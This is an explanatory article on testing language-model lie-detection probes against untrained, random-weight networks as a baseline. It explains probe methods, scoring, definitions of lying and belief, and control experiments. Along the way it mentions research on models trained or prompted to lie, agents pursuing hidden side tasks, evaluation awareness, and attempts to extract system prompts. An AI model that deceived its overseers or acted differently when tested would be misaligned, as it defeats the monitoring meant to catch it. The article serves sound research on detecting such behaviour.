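# Probing untrained language models as a baseline for lie detection

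## Lie-detection probes and the reason for testing them on an untrained network

A lie-detection probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text, and outputs a score for whether the text is a lie. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers build probes because they hope to detect lies from these internal numbers even when the model's words don't reveal them.

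The untrained baseline is a control experiment for these probes. A researcher repeats the whole procedure on a network with the same design as the model under study, but with random weights instead of trained ones, and compares the two scores. The untrained network has learned no facts and pursues no aims, so if the probe does well on it too, the words of the text and the labels account for that much of the probe's success on the trained model.

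Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences, recorded the internal values of two open models as they processed each one, and trained a classifier to distinguish true from false. On topics absent from its training data, the classifier labelled 71% to 83% of sentences correctly on average, depending on the model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Their best probe for detecting AI agents working on a hidden side task scored 0.987, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

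Other results are much less encouraging. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors that use a model's internal numbers or its output probabilities. When a prompt induced the lying, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On models that the researchers had trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. So a probe can do well in one setting and poorly in another, and it is hard to predict the second score from the first without knowing which features the probe relied on.

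### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. The sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." has about eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. In the models that Azaria and Mitchell used, each list has 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to make them useful for prediction. In an untrained network the numbers are random, but "Canada" still gets the same list every time, and "Japan" gets a different one.

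The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in those same models). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. In models that write from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take their readings at the final token, as most earlier researchers did, because it is the only position that can draw on the whole sentence.

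Each part of a layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, rather than overwriting what it receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream at layer ℓ as the sum of the embedding h₀ and the outputs of every attention part and every MLP up to that layer. The original embedding is therefore still one of the terms at layer 12 or layer 30, though by then many other outputs have been added to it. The lists of numbers at each layer and position are the network's activations, which a probe takes as input.

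### How researchers train and score a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic method, which is to generate representations with a model and then train a separate classifier to predict some property from them, without changing the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use this method on datasets that include true and false sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They run each sentence through the model and save one layer's activation at the closing full stop. This gives a list of numbers for each sentence, labeled 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

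The next step is to find a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. Logistic regression does this by optimisation. It fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to the label, where h is the activation, w·h is a weighted sum of its numbers, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another method, which needs no optimisation, is to subtract the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. The result, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, points from the false group to the true one. Both probes are linear because the score is based on a weighted sum.

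Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. If the training sentences also vary in another feature whose direction overlaps with the direction for truth, logistic regression shifts its direction away from the overlap to separate the examples cleanly. Marks and Tegmark found that on larger models the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression. Its direction also had more effect in most of their tests when they added it back into the network to make the model treat false statements as true.

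A probe's score on its own training examples means little, because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise them. Marks and Tegmark train probes on a random 80% of a dataset and test them on the remaining 20%. A harder test is transfer, in which the test data are constructed differently from the training data. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" sentences. In the two larger models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

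The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the ranking matters, so the researcher does not have to choose a threshold. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards.

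### Four things a probe might detect

A good AUROC shows that the probe predicts the label, but not what the label stands for. The literature on lie detection has at least four candidates, and the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" can illustrate all of them.

The first is the wording. Suppose a dataset contains true and false sentences about which country a city is in. If few of the cities are Canadian, but the wrong countries are picked evenly from a list, the word "Canada" will appear mostly in false sentences. A classifier can use that pattern without any information about geography. This concern also arises in practice. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) acknowledges that its deception probe may partly respond to text about deception, whether or not the text is deceptive.

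A sentence is true or false depending on whether it matches the world, so the sentence about Chicago is false no matter who says it or why. Researchers train truth probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones. Marks and Tegmark exclude both deception and mere compliance from their scope, as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says Paris is in Egypt.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. A model that believed Chicago is in Canada would be mistaken, not lying, if it said so. Under the definition that Hollinsworth and colleagues use, the same model would state a "knowing falsehood" if it said that Chicago is in the United States, even though that is true. Two models can also give identical denials when only one of them is lying.

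Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they use working definitions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar definition of "default belief", which it checks by sampling five replies from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: a clear statement of the fact in the preceding text, an answer the model gives once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or a training history in which the model could only have done well by learning the fact.

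Showing that a model intends to deceive requires still more evidence. A model might tell a user that Chicago is in Canada to make the user believe it, or because the user wanted a wrong answer for a pub quiz. Ren and colleagues include the intent to convince in their definition of lying, but they build it into their scenarios and do not check for it in each case. Cooney and colleagues leave intent out of their definition, and Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they do not try to detect it. Much of what is called deception detection therefore detects only statements that contradict a belief.

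These targets are hard to distinguish because a single set of labels often fits several of them. For example, in one experiment on language models, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Those labels track falsehood, contradiction of a belief and obedience to an instruction at once.

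*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) turns this kind of overlap into an exact result. In its task, the prescribed answer is the truth when a model answers an ally and the opposite when it answers a rival. A probe trained only on the truthful cases could be tracking either the true answer or the prescribed answer, because the two are always the same there. In the deceptive cases they always differ, so the probe's AUROCs for the true answer and the prescribed answer must add up to one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

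### The argument for the untrained baseline

The untrained network offers a way to take at least the first candidate, wording, out of the reckoning. The argument runs as follows.

1. A probe with a high score on held-out examples has found something in the activations that predicts the label.
2. An untrained network has no beliefs and no aims.
3. Whatever score the same kind of probe reaches on an untrained network, with the same texts and labels, therefore requires neither.
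4. Only the excess of the trained model's score over that level can be evidence of belief or intention.

The practice of testing probes on untrained networks predates lie-detection probes. Belinkov's review cites several studies of grammar and meaning that trained probes on randomised networks and found that even random features carry considerable usable information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently significant "responses" from a standard analysis. The paper recommends also running any method for explaining a network on a randomised copy, and focusing on how much higher the trained network scores.

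Whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as a belief. It holds easily on the definition of Ren and colleagues, since a network with random weights produces arbitrary tokens and gives no consistent answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for belief, and two of them are unavailable because an untrained network lacks consistent answers or a training history. The third is a clear statement in the preceding text. Read literally, this criterion would credit even a random network with beliefs, because it depends only on the text. But they use it only for models they call competent, which excludes an untrained network. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, supports this restriction. Attributing beliefs helps to predict the answers of highly capable models, and it generally becomes more useful as capability rises.

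Step 3 needs more care than it usually gets, because the untrained network has no beliefs but the text it processes may come from a model that does. In many deception datasets, a trained model wrote the replies, and a model that is lying may write shorter or vaguer ones. These differences will affect the untrained network's activations, so the probe can use them. The probe's score therefore shows how well it can do when the network supplying the activations has no beliefs, but not that belief played no part in producing the text.

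How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that relies on wording is close to worthless under the strong hope but may still be useful under the weak one. Even then, a plain text classifier might do the same job without access to the model's internals.

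### In what sense the untrained score is a lower bound

A probe's score on an untrained network, called the untrained floor, is a lower bound on the score achievable from the text and labels alone. The floor varies a great deal with the data. Bao and colleagues found a floor near chance on one set of animal facts, while in the *Dead Salmons* experiments no layer of a trained model beat its randomised copies at judging the sentiment of film reviews.

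The score on an untrained network is only a lower bound on what surface cues can yield. The random layers mix the words together in ways nobody chose for the task, and a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the result. A classifier that counts words directly may do better, and one that also takes account of phrases may do better still. Suppose a probe scores 0.95 on a trained model and 0.75 on an untrained one. If a simple word-counting classifier scores 0.93 on the same sentences, nearly all of the 0.20 gap could come from wording cues that the probe could not recover from the random activations.

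A probe's score must therefore exceed the floor to count as evidence of belief, though exceeding it is not sufficient. A model that fails this test could still hold beliefs. If the wording of a dataset already reveals the labels, the model could hold beliefs about every sentence and the probe would still score no higher on it than on the untrained network. *Dead Salmons* makes the same point about parts of speech: layers that fail to beat the randomised network may still carry the information, since much of it is already present in the embeddings.

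Outperforming an untrained network is not enough to show that a probe detects beliefs, and the paper itself calls this kind of correction "a low bar". Training also teaches a network other things, such as which words tend to follow which. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a sentence and the probability that a large trained model assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for their city sentences, so a probe that detected only probability could easily beat the untrained baseline. For the negated versions of the same sentences it was −0.63, so the same probe would tend to classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

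## Kinds of untrained network, and controls that are mistaken for them

There are several ways to make an untrained network. Each method preserves something different, so a probe may reach a different floor on each.

| Network | How to make it | What it shares with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Load the copy that the developers saved before training began | The architecture and the starting point |
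| Fresh random weights | Draw every weight anew | The architecture, and the mean and spread of each weight matrix if the researcher matches them |
| Shuffled weights | Put the entries of each trained matrix in random order | The architecture and every individual value, but not its place |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | Randomise the attention and MLP weights and leave the embedding table alone | The architecture and the learned word vectors |

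A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in training. The Pythia models, a family of open models made for research, come with step-0 checkpoints, saved before training begins, but most models don't. A researcher without one can initialize new weights randomly with the developers' method, which gives another untrained network of the same kind.

Training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, so a step-0 network may differ from the trained one in ways that have nothing to do with knowledge. A researcher can reduce the difference by drawing each matrix from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. Shuffling the weights within each trained matrix preserves more, because it keeps every trained value, including any extreme ones that a Gaussian would almost never produce. The researcher must shuffle each matrix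 independently, because reordering the hidden units of an MLP and then reordering the next matrix to match gives a network that looks scrambled but computes exactly what the trained one computes.

### Why trained embeddings matter

In a random embedding table, no word is meaningfully closer to one word than to another, so "Canada" is about as far from "Japan" as from "of". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For two random lists of 4,096 numbers, it is typically within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero. Training moves words that occur in similar contexts towards each other, because this helps the network predict text.

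The floor will tend to be higher with trained embeddings than with random ones, especially in transfer tests where the vocabulary changes. Suppose the lies in a probe's training data often contain "secretly", and the lies in its test data contain "covertly" instead. With random embeddings, what the probe learned about "secretly" doesn't help with "covertly". Trained embeddings give the two words similar vectors, so a probe that scores one highly will tend to score the other highly too.

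A network with trained embeddings is a doubtful stand-in for one that has learned nothing, because an embedding table that places "Paris" close to "France" already holds a little geography. Zhong and Andreas also showed in 2024 that transformers (the architecture behind current language models) can acquire algorithmic skills when researchers train only the embeddings and leave every other weight random. It makes sense to report the score with trained embeddings separately, because the difference between it and the score with random embeddings roughly estimates how much a probe gains from word meanings rather than word identities.

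### What sparse autoencoders find in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these four kinds of network, leaving out shuffled weights. It used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features in a network's activations without labels, and did not study lie detection.

Sparse autoencoders are used because a single number in an activation seldom stands for a single concept. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers if each concept has its own direction and only a few are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and its decoder computes an approximation of h, ĥ = Wz + b. Training minimizes the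 difference between ĥ and h. Each entry of z is called a latent, and its direction is the corresponding column of W.

Heap and colleagues mostly used lists 64 times as long as the activation and kept only the 32 largest entries. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that makes 262,144 latents, at most 32 of which are active at any token.

Nobody can inspect so many latents by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most. They then test the description. In detection, a language model uses the description to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether the right ones are marked. EleutherAI, the research group whose software Heap and colleagues used, regards fuzzing as closer than detection to the original test, in which a model predicts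 the activations themselves and which takes more compute. An AUROC near 1 means the description fits the latent well.

The experiments covered Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- a version with fresh Gaussian weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and output matrices left in place;
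- the step-0 checkpoint;
- the trained model with noise for input, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

For each version and layer they studied, the researchers trained an autoencoder on 100 million tokens of text and scored 100 of its latents. They also measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, using cosine similarity and explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures). Another metric, the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, applies only to the trained version, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

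On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across layers, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. The reconstruction metrics showed a broadly similar pattern. The paper plots most of these results but also prints scores for a few randomly chosen latents. In layers 0 to 16, ten latents from the trained model average 0.92, ten from random layers above trained embeddings average 0.83, and ten from the noise version average 0.51. Ten latents are too few to establish a difference between the trained model and the random layers, but the noise version is plainly lower.

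The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens, and when they varied the length of the list and the number of active entries on a smaller model. But random networks scored relatively poorly at 70 million parameters, and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew. This fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that description scores separated trained from random single-layer networks well.

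The random networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because their matching procedure preserves the size of the trained model's weights, while the step-0 checkpoint's weights differ in size.

Trained and random networks did differ in the kind of latent they produced. For each latent, the researchers measured the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained model but tended to stay low in the random networks. The two printed examples from layer 16 of the trained model have entropies of 0.41 and 0.54, compared with 0.00 and 0.15 for the examples from random layers above trained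 embeddings.

One latent in the step-0 network responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about people, medical simulators or running shoes. A latent in the trained model responds to many different numbers, such as those in street addresses, and its description still scores 0.957. The random networks generally lacked latents that were both this varied and this easy to describe, and the more tokens a latent in them responded to, the worse its description tended to fit.

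Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network would have describable latents, and don't choose between them. The first is that language is already sparse, since any passage uses only a few of the available words and concepts, and random layers preserve that structure. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the features stay the same and only their directions change. The second is that random layers add sparsity. In a toy experiment, small random networks produced fairly sparse-looking outputs even from Gaussian noise.

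The noise version has all the trained weights, yet its description scores are at chance, while networks with no trained weights score well. Unlike the noise version, the random networks have a consistent vector for each word, which is all a probe needs to exploit wording. A researcher who used the noise version as a baseline for a lie detector would probably get a reassuringly low score even if the dataset was full of verbal giveaways, because the noise removes the giveaways along with everything else.

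### Controls that leave the network trained

Papers on probes often report other controls that randomise the probe, the labels or the numbers passed to the probe, but keep the network's trained weights. These controls rule out real errors, but not the possibility that a probe relies on wording.

One such control replaces the probe's direction with a random one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use in six open models. They computed it as a difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts, with framings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and tested it on prompts from an honesty benchmark and from real conversations. Every model's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Heidari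 et al. conclude that the separation comes from the direction they found, not from some general property of the activations.

This control is easy to pass. The average AUROC over many random directions is 0.5 whatever the data, because each direction is as likely as its opposite, and if one gives 0.6 the other gives 0.4. Only the spread around 0.5 is informative, and with thousands of dimensions it can be narrow even when the two groups are easy to separate. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal spread in each, and lies and honest replies are four standard deviations apart along one direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.998. A typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with it, so the groups are only 4/64 of a standard deviation apart along the random direction, and the AUROC is about 0.52. These figures are the same whether the separating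 direction represents deceit, the length of the reply or the word "evaluator".

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of test prompts differ in topic, style and length. They reply that the pairs used to build the direction match in all three and differ only in words that indicate testing or deployment. That is a reasonable defence against length and topic, but those words could still explain the scores. In one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, the score at the final token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. Running the same test with random weights would help show how much of that early signal comes from the words alone.

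A random readout can perform better than a random probe direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of an autoencoder's features at random values. These versions nearly matched fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in probing (0.69 against 0.72). Here too the language model was trained, so the result concerns the autoencoder used to examine it, whereas Heap and colleagues varied the language model itself.

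Another common control is to shuffle the labels. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, built a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its confidential instructions. It adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the user's message, records the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, and passes these probabilities to a small classifier. When both the attacks and the confidential texts were absent from the training data, the detector's AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.999, depending on the model and the type of leak. When the researchers retrained the classifier on randomly assigned labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.500 and 0.531.

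Shuffled labels test the evaluation procedure. If a probe scores well on them, something is wrong, such as the same examples appearing in both the training and test data. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including superficial cues. A probe trained on shuffled labels should therefore score at chance whether the original probe relied on those cues or on something deeper.

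A variant of the same detector omitted the added sentence and used only the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. It scored between 0.954 and 0.998 on familiar kinds of attack against system prompts, but between 0.545 and 0.887 with new attacks and new prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on surface patterns. They report no shuffled-label result for this variant, but it would almost certainly have passed that control, since its high scores on familiar attacks also depended on a real relation between text and labels.

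Both controls can miss a cue in the wording. Suppose a lie-detection dataset has 500 lies and 500 honest replies, and the word "certainly" occurs in 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest replies. A probe that detects only this word has an AUROC of 0.90. Random directions always average 0.5. If the researcher shuffles the labels, "certainly" will occur in about half of each group, so a retrained probe will also score about 0.5. Both controls give the expected results, even though the original probe doesn't detect lying. By contrast, a network with random weights still gives "certainly" its own vector, so a new probe trained on that network may recover much of the original probe's advantage over chance.

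Random projection is perhaps the easiest control to confuse with a random network, because both involve multiplying by random matrices. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to recover features of short stories from a model's activations, such as whether a character acted intentionally. One check used a random projection to compress the trained model's activations to 64 numbers before training the probe. This tests how much the probe depends on the full activation. What the model learned in training can still affect those 64 numbers, so this control is not an untrained baseline.

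The original probes generally did better than the ones trained on 64 numbers, but so would a probe that detects a single word. In the earlier example with two groups four standard deviations apart, a random projection from 4,096 dimensions to 64 typically leaves them half a standard deviation apart, and the AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.64. The loss is the same whether the probe detects a verbal cue or a belief. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the stories, giving more weight to rarer words. Comparing the original probes with this classifier does address wording. In the three largest of the five models they probed, each with at least 4 billion parameters, the original probes beat the word classifier at most layers. The paper does not report this for the two smaller models.

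### Control tasks and selectivity

An older control tests how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they created a task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label from the same set and keeps it wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It can only guess the labels of words that never occur in the training data.

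Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Using activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer was almost identical on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The MLP's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar in an accessible form, since the same probe can learn almost any assignment of labels to familiar words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and cost only 0.1 points of accuracy. (Voita and Titov later proposed another way to take the probe's effort into account, by measuring how compactly it can encode the labels.)

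Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as complementary to baselines with random representations. A control task assigns random labels to the trained network's inputs, whereas the untrained baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the network. A selective probe can still rely on the word "certainly", because memorising one word takes far less capacity than memorising random labels for a whole vocabulary. For lie detection, a control task therefore helps in choosing the kind of probe, while an untrained network helps in interpreting a probe's score on a given dataset.

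### Whether random weights are a fair comparison

Random weights remove a model's knowledge, but they also change the scale of the activations and the way information moves between positions in the text. Some of the gap between trained and untrained scores could come from these changes rather than from the missing knowledge.

The scale of a network's activations can affect a probe's score. In Heap and colleagues' examples, which show one latent from layer 12 of each network, the strongest activation is 8 in the trained model, 13 in the step-0 checkpoint and 46 in random layers above trained embeddings. Each figure comes from a single latent, so they only suggest how far scale can vary. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights. If one network's activations are ten times smaller than another's, the probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the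 same output, and the penalty becomes a hundred times larger. The probe may then score worse even though the activations contain the same information.

Mixing across positions is harder to equalise. When the random weights are small, attention spreads almost evenly, so the final token receives something close to an average of all the tokens before it. In a reply of 200 tokens, "certainly" would make up about 1/200 of that average. A trained model can carry one word forward and give little weight to most of the others, so a probe on it might outperform one on the untrained network simply because a verbal cue reaches the position where the probe reads.

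Training can also make words harder to recover. Hewitt and Liang report that a linear probe on ELMo had 71.2% accuracy on the random-label task at the first layer and 65.2% at the second, which suggests that each word's identity was less accessible at the second layer. An untrained network might then preserve a verbal cue better than a trained one, and the gap in probe accuracy between them would understate what the trained model adds.

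Standardising the activations is part of the remedy. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the mean of the training examples and divides by their standard deviation, then chooses the penalty separately for each network. This removes most differences in scale, but not differences in attention. Testing the probe on activations averaged over all positions, as well as on those at the final token, shows whether the result depends on how well a network carries information to the end of the text.

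It also helps to use several kinds of untrained network and several random seeds, each of which produces different weights. Heap and colleagues ran five seeds, but only on their smallest model. If a probe scores 0.74 on a step-0 checkpoint, 0.76 on fresh weights and 0.75 on shuffled ones, the choice among them hardly matters. If the scores are 0.60, 0.78 and 0.70, and each is stable across seeds, the researcher should use 0.78 as the floor. None of these networks has beliefs, so the highest score shows what a probe can achieve without beliefs, while the lower scores may only reflect networks that preserve less information about the words.

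## What a random network keeps of a text and what it lacks

Random weights scramble a text the same way every time, so a probe can often recover which words a sentence contains, and sometimes which combinations of words. It can't recover which words have similar meanings or which sentences are true, because the weights don't depend on language or the world.

### Why word identity survives random layers

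Random word vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, even the word closest to "Canada" among 100,000 others typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it.

This lets a probe detect a single word in a sum of many. Suppose a network adds up the vectors of 200 different words, each vector having 4096 numbers and length 1, and the probe takes the dot product of the total with the vector for "Canada". If "Canada" is one of the words, its vector contributes 1 to the score. The others contribute small positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, leaving noise of about √(200/4096), or 0.22. The word therefore shifts the score by about four and a half times the noise. With only 50 numbers per vector, the noise would be about √(200/50), or 2, which is twice the word's contribution.

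Multiplying all the vectors by a large random matrix approximately preserves the angles between them, so each word gets a new direction of its own. Nonlinear steps distort these angles more. When two vectors at right angles pass through a wide layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the outputs have a cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. After ten such layers the similarity is about 0.87, and all inputs have begun to look alike.

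Skip connections, the links that add each layer's output to the residual stream, limit this by keeping the original embedding in the total.

A skip connection passes a word's embedding to later layers only at the word's own position. Researchers often probe the closing full stop, which has the same embedding in every sentence. Information about a word such as "Canada" can reach that position only through attention, which in a random network averages over positions almost evenly. Each word adds its own fixed direction to that average, and a probe can learn which directions go with which label.

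In 2024 Sam Marks tested what probes could detect in a shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, with "not" in half of the statements, and trained probes on layer 14 at the final full stop. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect both the name and the "not".

A later test used longer texts, each ending in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Marks took the activations at the last word, and this time probes on the shuffled network were bad at detecting whether the word before it was "true" or "false". This is probably because the skip connections carry the last word's embedding forward at full strength, while attention dilutes the word before it.

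Information about words also persists in untrained LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained a classifier to identify a nearby word from the activation at one word, choosing from about 1,000 candidates. The classifier did better with untrained LSTMs than with any trained one.

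Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran a similar test on vectors that represent whole sentences. The classifier had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Its accuracy was 97.1% with a random projection of the word vectors and 94.1% with a random LSTM, compared with 93.5% and 79.9% for two trained systems, InferSent and SkipThought. So if a dataset's wording gives away the labels, a classifier may detect this from a random network's vectors at least as well as from a trained network's.

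### Why related words look unrelated

Random embeddings carry no information about which words are similar, so a cue learned in training helps on a test item only if the same words appear in it. The amount of data used to train the probe therefore matters far more when the network is untrained. Zhang and Bowman also trained classifiers to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. When they used all their labelled sentences, the first layer of an untrained LSTM gave 93.8% accuracy, and the first layer of their most extensively trained language model gave 96.7%. With the same networks but only 1% of the sentences, the figures were 74.5% and 94.8%, so the gap grew from about 3 points to 20.

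Zhang and Bowman suggest that, given enough data, the classifier memorises configurations of words and their labels. Their results for random embeddings with no layers above them fit this. With all the data, the classifier scored 90.2% on these embeddings, almost the same as the 89.9% from a rule that assigns each word its most frequent label. With 1% of the data, the untrained LSTM scored below the rule's 81.8%.

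Many lie detection datasets have only a few hundred examples. On a dataset this small, the trained model may outscore the untrained one partly because it can apply a cue from one word to a related word, rather than because it represents truth or belief. A researcher can check for this by training the probes on more examples and seeing whether the untrained model's score rises.

Losing information about word similarity reduces accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In *EigenNoise*, Heidenreich and Williams (2022) compared random word vectors with GloVe vectors, which reflect how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. They kept both sets fixed and trained only a classifier on top. For parts of speech, accuracy was 77.1% with random vectors and 88.1% with GloVe. Adding a window of ten surrounding words to the classifier's input lowered accuracy only to 85.0% with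 GloVe but to 60.0% with random vectors, perhaps because each extra random vector is noise unless its word appeared often enough in the classifier's training data. For recognising the emotion in a tweet, random vectors gave 39.5% and GloVe 61.2%. For recognising the writer's stance on an issue, both gave 65.7%.

Wieting and Kiela tested sentence encoders that captured word similarity through trained word vectors but were otherwise random. The encoders combined these vectors using a random projection, a random LSTM or a related random network, and each produced 4,096 numbers per sentence. Over ten tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase, the trained InferSent system beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, although it used older word vectors.

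These encoders correspond to random layers above trained embeddings, so their results are weak evidence about a fully random network. But they suggest that good word vectors are nearly enough for a high score on many tasks. If a lie-detection probe on a trained model beats one on a fully random network, most of the advantage could come from the trained word vectors.

Whether the similarities between words survive shuffling also depends on the method. Marks permuted each weight matrix along its last dimension. If this reorders the numbers in every word's vector in the same way, the angles between the vectors don't change, so all the similarities remain. To remove them, a researcher has to shuffle each word's vector separately.

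### When a label depends on a combination of words

Some labels depend on two words together but on neither alone. Suppose a dataset contains statements about cities along with the negation of each, and most of the affirmative statements that mention China are true, so their negations are mostly false. Over the whole dataset, neither "China" nor "not" predicts the label by itself, but a statement with "China" is likely to be true if it lacks "not" and false if it contains it.

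The simplest pattern of this kind is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present. A linear probe can't compute XOR from the two features separately. If the four cases (neither feature, only the first, only the second, both) are equally common, the probe can get at most three right, for an accuracy of 75%.

A single ReLU unit can supply what is missing. Write each feature as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The product ab is then −1 exactly when XOR is true, and for all four cases

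ReLU(a + b) = (1 + a + b + ab) / 2.

Rearranging gives ab = 2·ReLU(a + b) − 1 − a − b. This is a weighted sum of the unit's output and the two features, so a linear probe with access to all three can compute XOR perfectly. A random unit is harder to use because it weights a and b arbitrarily and mixes in everything else in the text. But a network has many random units, and a probe may find a weighted sum of them in which ab is detectable.

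Fabien Roger tried this in a toy test prompted by Marks's experiments. Roger passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, treating each position in the vector as a feature. A probe could recover the XOR of two features when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every feature appeared only once.

The number of pairs may explain why. A vector with 1,000 different features has 499,500 pairs of features, too many for a layer with 1,000 outputs to represent separately. If the vector instead holds 20 features copied 50 times each, it has only 190 pairs of different features. Roger noted that transformers often represent features redundantly, though perhaps not as much as the effect requires.

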